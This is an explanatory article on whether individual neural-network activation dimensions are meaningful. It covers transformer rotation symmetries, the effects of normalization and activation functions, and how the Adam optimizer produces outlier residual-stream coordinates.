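# Do the individual dimensions of neural network activations carry meaning, and what does the answer imply for probes?

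## What does it mean to say that an activation axis is special?

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, with one axis for each position in the list. These native axes are the coordinate directions in which the computer happens to store the activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, disagree about whether a single native axis means anything by itself or whether only the whole vector does.

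Neuroscientists had the same argument earlier about brain cells. The neuron doctrine holds that one understands a nervous system by understanding how its single cells respond and what role they play in larger circuits. This approach had its most famous successes in the visual system, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts. The opposing view holds that the pattern across a whole population of cells carries the information. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence on both sides. Some cells in the human medial temporal lobe fire for one particular person or object, however it is presented, while many cells in macaque frontal lobes respond to several task variables at once. The answer for brains seems to depend on the region and the task.

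### Streams, neurons and features

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Its value at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. Both layers read from the stream through one matrix multiplication and add their result back through another.

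The MLP has a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the stream. The MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and then multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of this hidden layer after the nonlinearity. Some authors also call a coordinate of the residual stream a "neuron", which is confusing because no activation function acts on those coordinates one by one.

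A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Much of the field assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation vector as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

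A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and use the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. It also favors the view that axes are special, because it implies that a feature would, in the ideal case, lie along a single axis.

Researchers have two main tools for finding such directions. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a property chosen in advance. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, which amounts to picking one direction, while a probe on a single unit uses only one coordinate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and reconstructs each activation vector from a few active entries, or latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron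 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) describes SAEs as a way to decompose the neuron basis into more interpretable units, which only makes sense if the neurons are not interpretable enough.

### One cloud of points, two sets of axes

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is 2 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and the second is 2 if the text is about sport and 0 otherwise, so every text falls on one of four points. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the point (x, y) gets the new coordinates ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

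| Text | Native coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor sport | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French only | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Sport only | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| French and sport | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

The distance between "French only" and "sport only" is 2.83 in both columns, and every other distance is also unchanged. Rotations preserve distances in any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies each vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning QᵀQ is the identity, so the distance between Qa and Qb equals the distance between a and b. Lengths and angles stay the same for the same reason.

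In the native column, the first number is enough to tell whether the text is French. In the rotated column, neither number is enough by itself. The first is 0 both for a text with neither property and for a text with both, and the second depends only on how many of the two properties are present. The French feature, which had a value of 2 on one native axis, now has a value of 1.41 on each of the two rotated axes. The rotation loses no information, because adding the two rotated coordinates and dividing by √2 gives back the original 0 or 2 exactly. A linear probe that can use both coordinates can therefore do equally well with either set of axes, but a reader who can look at only one coordinate does better with the native axes.

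The spreading gets much worse with more dimensions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature in a random direction of a d-dimensional space puts about 1/√d of its magnitude on each coordinate. For d = 2 that is 0.71, which matches the table. For the 1,280-dimensional residual stream of the model they studied, it is under 3%. If all features lay in random directions there, each coordinate would hold a small part of nearly every feature.

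In the rotated column, both axes are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to two unrelated things. The usual example, also given in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), is a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. Here the two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so each could have had its own axis. The review lists this kind of misalignment between features and axes as one possible cause of polysemanticity. It also mentions redundancy, where noise during training leads the network to spread one feature over several neurons. But the most influential explanation is that networks have more features than dimensions.

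### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active as well. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active at the same time, and the extra features may be worth the interference.

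Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. The input x has n made-up features, each zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix W maps them to a smaller number of hidden values, h = Wx, and the network reconstructs the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature. With five features and two hidden dimensions, a network trained on dense features represents only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

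The reason lies in two competing terms. Without the final ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises whenever two feature directions overlap. In a linear network, adding a feature beyond the number of dimensions never reduces the sum of the two terms. With a ReLU, it can. If only one feature is active, an overlap that pushes the estimate of an absent feature below zero adds no error, because the ReLU clips the estimate to zero. The first features to share a dimension therefore point in opposite directions.

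Nothing in this set-up determines the pentagon's orientation. Replacing W by OW, where O is any orthogonal matrix, leaves the network's output unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. What the first hidden coordinate means is therefore an accident of training. Elhage and colleagues then put a second ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx). This removes the symmetry, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and gives different results if the vector is rotated first.

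For each sparsity level shown, the paper examines the lowest-loss network out of 1,000 trained with ten features and five hidden neurons. When features were present at least about half of the time, every neuron was monosemantic, meaning it stood for one feature. When they were present 20–50% of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while the next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code. At 5–8% no neuron was monosemantic, and at 4% or less each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so these differences came from the statistics of the data. The paper says it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a nonlinearity guarantees monosemantic neurons.

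### Four claims about an axis

People who say that an axis is special may mean that it is

- privileged: the architecture or the training process treats it differently from other directions;
- aligned: it coincides with the direction of a feature;
- monosemantic: it responds to one thing only;
- convergent: it recurs across separately trained networks.

An axis is usually privileged because a function acts on each coordinate separately. Much work on single neurons rests on the hope that a privileged axis also has the other three properties. Privilege does give features an incentive to line up with the axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) says that activations may cluster along the axes privileged by the elementwise Tanh function, but that this has to be tested after training. In the ReLU networks with sparse features, the need to represent more features than there are dimensions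 outweighs the incentive to align.

An axis can also align with a feature without being privileged. Suppose we rotate a set of word embeddings until the difference between "man" and "woman" lies along the first axis, then apply the reverse rotation to the weights that come next. The network still computes the same function, but its first axis now coincides with a gender direction. Elhage and colleagues write that alignment requires a privileged basis. That seems right about what training produces on its own, but wrong as a statement about geometry.

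An aligned axis also doesn't have to be monosemantic. If the pentagon is rotated so that one of its five features lies exactly on the first axis, that axis still responds to the other four. The two neighbouring features register on it at 0.31 of their strength, and the two far ones at −0.81.

The evidence on convergence looks contradictory. The Gabor-like units of the primary visual cortex are strongly convergent, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives them as an example of axes that appear reliably in one place. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found much less convergence in image classifiers. Their networks did have a privileged basis: after a random rotation of a layer, retraining the later layers could not restore the lost accuracy. But when they trained the same architecture from different random starts and matched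 the neurons as well as possible, the correlation between matched neurons stayed far from 1 and hardly changed as the networks got wider. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between matched neurons in two untrained networks.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023), however, reports support for a "convergent basis hypothesis", partly from a similar network. In that network, the axes of separate training runs matched each other better than rotated axes did. Both results can be true, because Brown and colleagues tested whether networks arrive at the same basis, while *Soft Matching Distance* tested whether the match is better than that of an arbitrary basis, which is a much weaker condition. Convergence is a matter of degree, so a claim about it means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

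Networks can also converge on the same axis even if nobody can say what it stands for. For example, two networks could both develop a unit for the same odd mixture of commas and French. De Varda and colleagues explicitly distinguish tests of convergence, which need only a second network or a brain for comparison, from tests of content, which need an outside target such as sentiment or grammatical number.

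Researchers use the word "privileged" in different ways. De Varda and colleagues use it for both convergence and content. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses it for axes that are consistent between individual brains and between networks. In the transformer literature that began with Elhage and colleagues in 2021, it refers to what the architecture encourages. So one paper can report privileged axes in the residual stream, and another can say that the architecture gives the stream no privileged basis, without disagreeing about the facts.

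### What a polysemantic axis can still offer

A polysemantic axis can still be useful, as de Varda and colleagues argue, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and stores 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance at right angles, with French and sport mixed at 45 degrees on the first two axes, as in the table above. The first axis responds to both features, so it is a poor detector of either, but its correlation with French is 0.71. A random direction does far worse because it mixes all 100 features, and its correlation with French is typically about 0.1. Even the best of 100 randomly rotated axes usually stays below 0.3.

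To test whether a native axis is special, we therefore compare it with a random direction in the same space, and the result determines which methods are worth using. If the axes are arbitrary, analyzing single units reveals nothing that analyzing random directions would not, and a ranking of neurons by how well they predict sentiment has no special significance. If the axes are not arbitrary, many standard methods for comparing networks with each other or with brains miss what the individual axes represent, because they use only the geometry of the whole population. For example, representational similarity analysis starts from the distances between activation vectors, which are the same in both columns of the table. It would give identical results for a network with one clean feature per axis and for a rotated copy whose axes each mix several features.

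Axes may also be special only to a degree. Across 12 language models, de Varda and colleagues found that native axes matched other models, brain responses and linguistic features better than randomly rotated axes did, but much worse than the best rotation they could find. This matters most for a probe that may use only a few coordinates, because it depends on features lying near the axes. A linear probe that can use all the coordinates doesn't have this limitation, since it can be fitted to any direction.

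## At which points in a network does the architecture single out axes?

The architecture leaves the axes arbitrary wherever we can rotate the activations and adjust the surrounding weights so that the network still computes the same function. Every trained network then has countless equivalents that use different coordinates, and the architecture favors none of them. The axes are privileged where no change of weights can compensate for a rotation. We can use algebra to work out which case applies at each point in a transformer, without looking at a trained model.

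### Rotating the residual stream

Let us leave out normalization at first. Each block reads the stream vector x through a matrix W, does something nonlinear with the result, and adds its output back through a matrix V:

x_new = x + V f(Wx).

In an MLP, f is the elementwise nonlinearity. In an attention layer, W is the query, key and value matrices stacked together, V is the output matrix, and f also depends on W's outputs for the other tokens.

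Now choose any orthogonal matrix R, and replace x by Rx, W by WRᵀ and V by RV. The block reads WRᵀRx, which equals Wx because RᵀR is the identity. So f receives the same input as before and returns the same output. The block then adds RVf(Wx) to Rx, and the sum is

Rx + RVf(Wx) = R(x + Vf(Wx)).

The result is the original vector rotated by R, so the next block also starts from a rotated vector, and the same argument applies to every later block. We replace the embedding matrix E, which turns each token into a vector, with RE. We also replace the unembedding matrix U, which turns the final vector x into one score per possible next token, with URᵀ. Since URᵀRx = Ux, every score stays the same for every input.

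The rotation never reaches f, so it doesn't matter how nonlinear f is. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity and the writing matrix restores it afterwards. But all blocks have to use the same R. *ARO* (2026) attributes this to the residual additions, because a block's output must be in the same axes as the vector it is added to.

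For a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the rotation R has about 8.4 million free parameters. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* concludes that the residual stream has no privileged basis, and that it doesn't really make sense to study its individual coordinates as if they were neurons. The first conclusion follows from the derivation, but the second also assumes that training doesn't favor the native axes. That assumption is doubtful for Adam, the usual optimizer, because it scales each weight's update separately.

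### What normalization changes

The derivation used Rᵀ only to undo R, so any invertible matrix M would work as well, with WM⁻¹ in place of W and MV in place of V. Elhage and colleagues make this general argument for word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. M may stretch some directions and shrink others, so even the lengths and angles in the stream would be arbitrary if all reads and writes were linear.

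Real transformers normalize the stream vector before each read, which limits the possible changes of basis to rotations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) allows any invertible matrix in its proofs until it adds normalization layers, when it has to make the same restriction.

Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other language models use RMSNorm. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain γᵢ:

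RMSNorm(x) = diag(γ) · √d · x/‖x‖.

RMSNorm divides x by a number that depends only on the length of x. Rotating x preserves its length, but stretching it along one axis doesn't. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. If we double the first coordinate, their lengths become 7.2 and 8.5, so RMSNorm divides them by different numbers. The next matrix can't correct for this, because the correction would have to depend on the input. *KroQuant* (2026) rotated random 64-dimensional vectors, normalized them and rotated them back. The result differed from plain RMSNorm by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error. For LayerNorm, the older alternative, the largest difference was 0.92.

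RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, and the network then multiplies the result by a matrix W. These two steps are the same as multiplying by W·diag(γ), so we can replace W with that product and set every gain to 1. The network still computes the same function, and RMSNorm now commutes with the rotation.

If we leave the gains where they are, much less symmetry remains. With gains of 1 and 3, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns diag(1, 3) into a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it. This matrix mixes the two coordinates, which no list of gains can do. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalization. A check of five public models found no such pair. The gains therefore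 single out the native axes in the stored weights but not in the function the network computes. Since folding the gains into W leaves that function unchanged, the function seems the better guide to whether a coordinate means anything.

Folding also requires the network to normalize each block's input. *QuaRot* (2024) explicitly assumes "pre-norm" networks, which normalize at the start of each block. Some transformers, including the original design, instead normalize after adding the block's output to the stream. The gains then also act on the vector that the skip connection carries onward, so a reading matrix can't absorb them completely. The same problem arises if a model normalizes a block's output, with gains, before adding it to the stream. In these designs the gains single out the native axes, but only through differences in scale.

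LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing by their standard deviation, applying the gains and adding a learned offset. Mean subtraction removes only the part of the vector that lies along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), which breaks the full rotation symmetry. For example, the point (2, 2) has a mean of 2 and becomes (0, 0). Rotating the original point by 45 degrees, as in the French and sport example, gives (0, 2.83), which mean subtraction turns into (−1.41, 1.41), and no rotation takes that back to zero. Even flipping the signs of some coordinates changes the mean. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the output scores changed by up to 106, while the same kind of change in RMSNorm models altered them by at most 0.00013.

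But the all-ones direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it gives no reason to look at one coordinate rather than another. Once we have folded the gains, we can still apply any rotation that keeps this direction fixed and adjust the weights to match, without changing the network's output. Keeping it fixed removes only one dimension out of thousands from the space we can rotate freely.

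We can also remove the mean subtraction, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) show in *SliceGPT*. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, the stream always has mean zero if we subtract the mean from every vector that the embedding or a block writes to it. LayerNorm's own subtraction is then redundant, and its offset becomes a bias in the next layer. This leaves RMSNorm, which has full rotation symmetry.

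In practice, mean subtraction may remove very little. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the hidden vectors of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3 were on average at 90 degrees to the all-ones direction even before normalization. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is usually within a degree or two of a right angle to any given direction, so the result is less surprising than the paper suggests. It mainly suggests that these models don't use the all-ones direction for anything special.

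The symmetry is exact enough to use for compressing models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the vectors between blocks onto their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and then deleted the directions with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its accuracy on tasks prompted without examples. In their 2023 paper on the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues also rotated a trained model, with almost no effect on its loss.

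Coarse rounding is an exception, because it acts on each coordinate separately. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, learned rotations of the attention values and MLP activations that made large outliers less common. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the rotations lowered the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Qwen-2.5 0.5B from 25.6 to 16.8. At normal precision the rotations made no difference, so the choice of axes can affect compression even where it doesn't change the function the network computes.

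### Why a ReLU breaks the symmetry

An MLP's hidden layer is different because the nonlinearity acts directly on each coordinate, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the input clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes about (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

The next layer can't undo this, because no matrix can separate points that have merged. After the clockwise rotation, ReLU sends the inputs (1, −1), (2, −2) and (3, −3) all to (0, 0), whereas in the native axes it sends them to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0).

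Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested this in a small image classifier. They transformed the input to one of its ReLU layers, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons. When they rotated one layer after another, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

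Reordering and positive rescaling do less harm because they are symmetries of ReLU. For several activation functions σ, Godfrey and colleagues work out which invertible matrices A have a matrix B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible A has such a B. For ReLU, A may only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. Since ReLU(3x) = 3·ReLU(x), we can triple a neuron's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three without changing the network's output. A negative factor doesn't work because ReLU would then clip the opposite half of the inputs.

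The sigmoid function only lets us reorder neurons. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), the same is true of GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in language models, while tanh also lets us flip signs. None of these functions lets us mix two neurons. The set of axes is therefore not arbitrary, although the order of the neurons is, as is the scale of each neuron's activations in a ReLU layer.

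Many current language models use a gated hidden layer called SwiGLU, which computes SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Bento and Seabra point out that rotating before SiLU or the coordinatewise product is not equivalent to rotating after it. But *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that because the W_up branch is linear, we can multiply a neuron's weights in that branch by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing what the network computes. The constant can be negative, so whether a SwiGLU neuron responds to French with a large positive or a large negative value is a matter of convention.

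This shows that the axes are privileged, but not that features line up with them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* tested whether the activation function influences how activations are arranged. It trained small image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with a version of tanh that acted along directions other than the native axes. After training, the activations clustered around or directly between the function's privileged directions and showed no alignment with the native axes. This is good evidence that the activation function can cause alignment, at least in small networks where the other choices, such as the optimizer, were as rotation-neutral as possible.

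Unlike its hidden layer, an MLP's output has arbitrary axes, because the matrix V has already mixed the neurons and any rotation of the residual stream also rotates the output. ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, do have privileged axes in their residual streams because they apply a nonlinearity directly to the stream.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much weight the second token's value vector gets in the first token's output. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

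The architecture constrains the basis of a head's value vectors even less than that of the residual stream. If we multiply all of a head's value vectors by an invertible matrix M, their weighted average is also multiplied by M, and we can cancel this by including M⁻¹ in the output matrix. Standard attention has no normalization in between, so M doesn't have to be a rotation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this symmetry for each head, along with the freedom to reorder the heads. But M can't mix coordinates from two heads with different attention weights, so the architecture separates the heads from one another without singling out axes within them.

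Queries and keys affect the network only through their dot products. Multiplying the keys by M and the queries by the transpose of M⁻¹ leaves every dot product unchanged, so M can again be any invertible matrix. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current models use, removes most of this freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. M must then commute with all of these rotations.

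*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that this leaves one rotation and one positive rescaling per pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, that is 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. So the architecture singles out 64 planes, but no axes within them. Given a convention for the scale, it can make sense to ask how strongly a query uses a pair, but not what either coordinate means on its own.

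Elhage and colleagues classified queries and keys as having no privileged basis. That was correct for their models, which added position information before computing the queries and keys, but needs this qualification for models with RoPE. They counted tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as privileged. By "tokens" they meant vectors with one entry per word in the vocabulary, all zero except a single 1. The embedding the network looks up for a token is already a residual-stream vector, so its coordinates are arbitrary.

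The table assumes a pre-norm transformer, except in the last row, with the gains and the mean subtraction folded into the neighbouring matrices.

| Site | Surviving symmetry | Does the architecture give a reason to read single coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Token identities and output scores | Renumbering the vocabulary | Yes, each coordinate stands for one token |
| Token embeddings, residual stream, outputs of MLP and attention layers | One rotation, shared by the whole network | No |
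| MLP hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling | Yes, but the scale is arbitrary |
| MLP hidden layer with GELU | Reordering | Yes |
| MLP hidden layer with SwiGLU | Reordering, rescaling by any nonzero number | Yes, but the scale and sign are arbitrary |
| Attention pattern | Reordering of heads only | Yes, each entry is the weight on one token |
| Attention values | Any invertible matrix within a head | No |
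| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix within a head | No |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | One rotation and one positive rescaling per pair | Only for pairs of coordinates |
| Residual stream of a ResNet with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling, shared by connected blocks | Yes, but the scale is arbitrary |

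## Why do a few residual-stream coordinates grow so large?

Tim Dettmers, who worked on running large language models at low numerical precision, found that some residual-stream coordinates have values up to 20 times as large as those of the other coordinates. Researchers call them outlier dimensions. They conflict with the rotation argument, which implies that no coordinate should stand out.

In their 2023 paper on the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues found outliers in their 200-million-parameter model too. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. A network may well need a very strong signal for something, but it is strange that the signal lies along a coordinate axis when it could take so many other directions.

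### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

Counting outliers requires an arbitrary threshold, so Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis instead:

kurtosis = mean((xᵢ − x̄)⁴) / (mean((xᵢ − x̄)²))².

Each mean is taken over the coordinates of a single activation vector. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

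A vector with 1,280 coordinates, one of them 20 and the rest 1 or −1 in about equal numbers, has a kurtosis of about 73. Its mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The fourth powers add up to 160,000 + 1,279, an average of about 126, and the squares add up to 400 + 1,279, an average of about 1.31. The kurtosis is the first average divided by the square of the second, or 126/1.31².

After a random rotation, the coordinates behave almost like independent draws from a Gaussian, so the kurtosis falls to about 3 and the largest coordinate is usually around 4. In the real model too, the kurtosis was far above 3 in the native axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. With 1,280 coordinates, chance rarely shifts the kurtosis by more than a few tenths, so a value well above 3 is good evidence that the native axes are special.

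A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes have no special role. If we replace the 20 in the example with 7.3, the kurtosis is about 3, but a random rotation would practically never produce a vector whose other 1,279 coordinates all have the same size. Elhage and colleagues mention another exception, in which features could lie exactly on the axes and have strengths that follow a Gaussian distribution. They consider this unlikely because many features seem to be sparse.

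Kurtosis also depends almost entirely on the largest coordinates. In the example, the single entry of 20 accounts for 99% of the sum of fourth powers, so the kurtosis of 73 contains almost no information about the other 1,279 axes.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Outliers can form without the two LayerNorm operations that depend on the axes, mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains, which were plausible causes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, and used one learned scale for all coordinates. The model performed as well as one with LayerNorm, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

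Rounding was another possible cause. Floating-point numbers lose precision when a computer adds values of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping a large signal in its own coordinate. Rotating the trained model changed the loss by much less than training with a new random seed does, so the finished model doesn't need its native axes to compute accurately. But rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

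To test that, they trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, the same rotation is applied between the residual stream and every layer, so all layers work in one set of axes and the stream uses another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read from the stream and every write to it has its own rotation. Both models can represent the same functions as an ordinary transformer and reached essentially the same loss. If training needed the native axes for numerical precision, the independent rotations should have raised the loss.

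In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues expressed each model's vectors in the axes that its layers use, the shared-rotation model had tails about as heavy as an ordinary model's. The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear along the axes in which the computer stores the layers' weights, and they become large only if many layers share those axes.

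This suggested that the cause was the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues considered this conclusion tentative because they reached it by ruling out other causes and could have missed one.

### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient g, times a learning rate η, from the weights w. If we rotate the weights by Q, the gradient rotates with them, and the step gives

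Qw − ηQg = Q(w − ηg).

This is the original result, rotated. Momentum, which averages past gradients, doesn't change that. If the architecture and the distribution of initial weights also have no preferred direction, training can't favor the native axes.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. It then moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is simply 1 or −1, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose two weights have the gradient (4, 1), and we use the same 45-degree rotation as in the French and sport example. In units of the learning rate, the first steps are:

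| | Gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native axes | (4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Rotated axes | (2.12, 3.54) | (−2.12, −3.54) | (−1, −1) |
| Rotated step, turned back to native axes | | (−4, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whether it is run in the native axes or the rotated ones. Adam moves both weights equally when run in the native axes, but only the first weight when run in the rotated ones.

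The example shows that Adam can break the symmetry, but not why a few coordinates become huge. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues found that lower learning rates produced smaller outliers, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's steps less adaptive. When they expanded the change in kurtosis in powers of the learning rate, the main increase came from terms beyond the leading one. This fits the evidence that large steps matter, but these results don't yet let us predict which coordinates will grow or by how much.

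### Changing the optimizer

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without Adam. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories reached an excess kurtosis above 100 with Adam, but stayed near 0 throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so poor training alone doesn't explain the difference.

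Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 in *From Attention to Activation*. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (a relative of Adam that also scales each weight's step), 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.2 with plain SGD. The SGD models trained for eight times as long, and the one with momentum reached a slightly better perplexity than the Adam model, 25.3 against 26.6.

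They then built an optimizer, OrthoAdam, to separate Adam's speed from the axes in which it scales updates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The kurtosis fell to 3.0, with a perplexity of 26.8. So per-coordinate scaling produces outliers when it acts in the same axes as the weights, but it isn't harmful in itself.

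Kaul and colleagues changed both the optimizer and the softmax function in the attention layers of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The modified function, softmax-1, adds 1 to softmax's denominator, so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1. With both changes, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token, which is the paper's headline result, and from 352 to 3.0 for the other tokens. They tested the changes separately in a 130-million-parameter model that was trained for longer.

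| GPT-2, 130 million parameters | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

For ordinary tokens, the optimizer accounts for nearly all of the difference. Reducing the first token's huge values requires both changes, which suggests that these values have a partly separate cause in attention. But the 446 is odd, because a completely rotation-neutral training process shouldn't put even one token's large value on an axis. Some dependence on the axes must have survived OrthoAdam's rotation.

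### What else keeps the axes special

The per-coordinate gains of the normalization layers are one remaining source. We can fold them into the neighboring weights after training, but during training they are separate parameters tied to the native axes. All the models in the table above had a single gain per normalization layer. When Kaul and colleagues restored per-coordinate gains in an ablation, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381, even with both OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

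Per-coordinate gains can cause outliers, but Adam also produces outliers without them, as seen in the model with one learned scale. When He et al. removed all learned parameters from the normalization layers, the resulting model had the highest kurtosis of the variants they compared.

Removing normalization altogether works much better. He and colleagues replaced it with smaller block outputs and a separate limit on the attention scores. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis exceeded 600, while the model without normalization stayed below 10 and had the same loss. Both used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so a per-coordinate optimizer doesn't produce extreme outliers in every architecture. (He and colleagues first average each coordinate's squared value over tokens, so their kurtosis has a minimum of 1 and isn't comparable with the other figures here.)

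They also derived an identity that helps to separate the size of a signal from its direction. Let X be a matrix with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · Kurt(X) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ².

The right-hand side becomes large if the vectors of different tokens point in similar directions. The left-hand side must then grow too, through either kurtosis or correlations between coordinates. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar token vectors, with an average similarity above 0.8.

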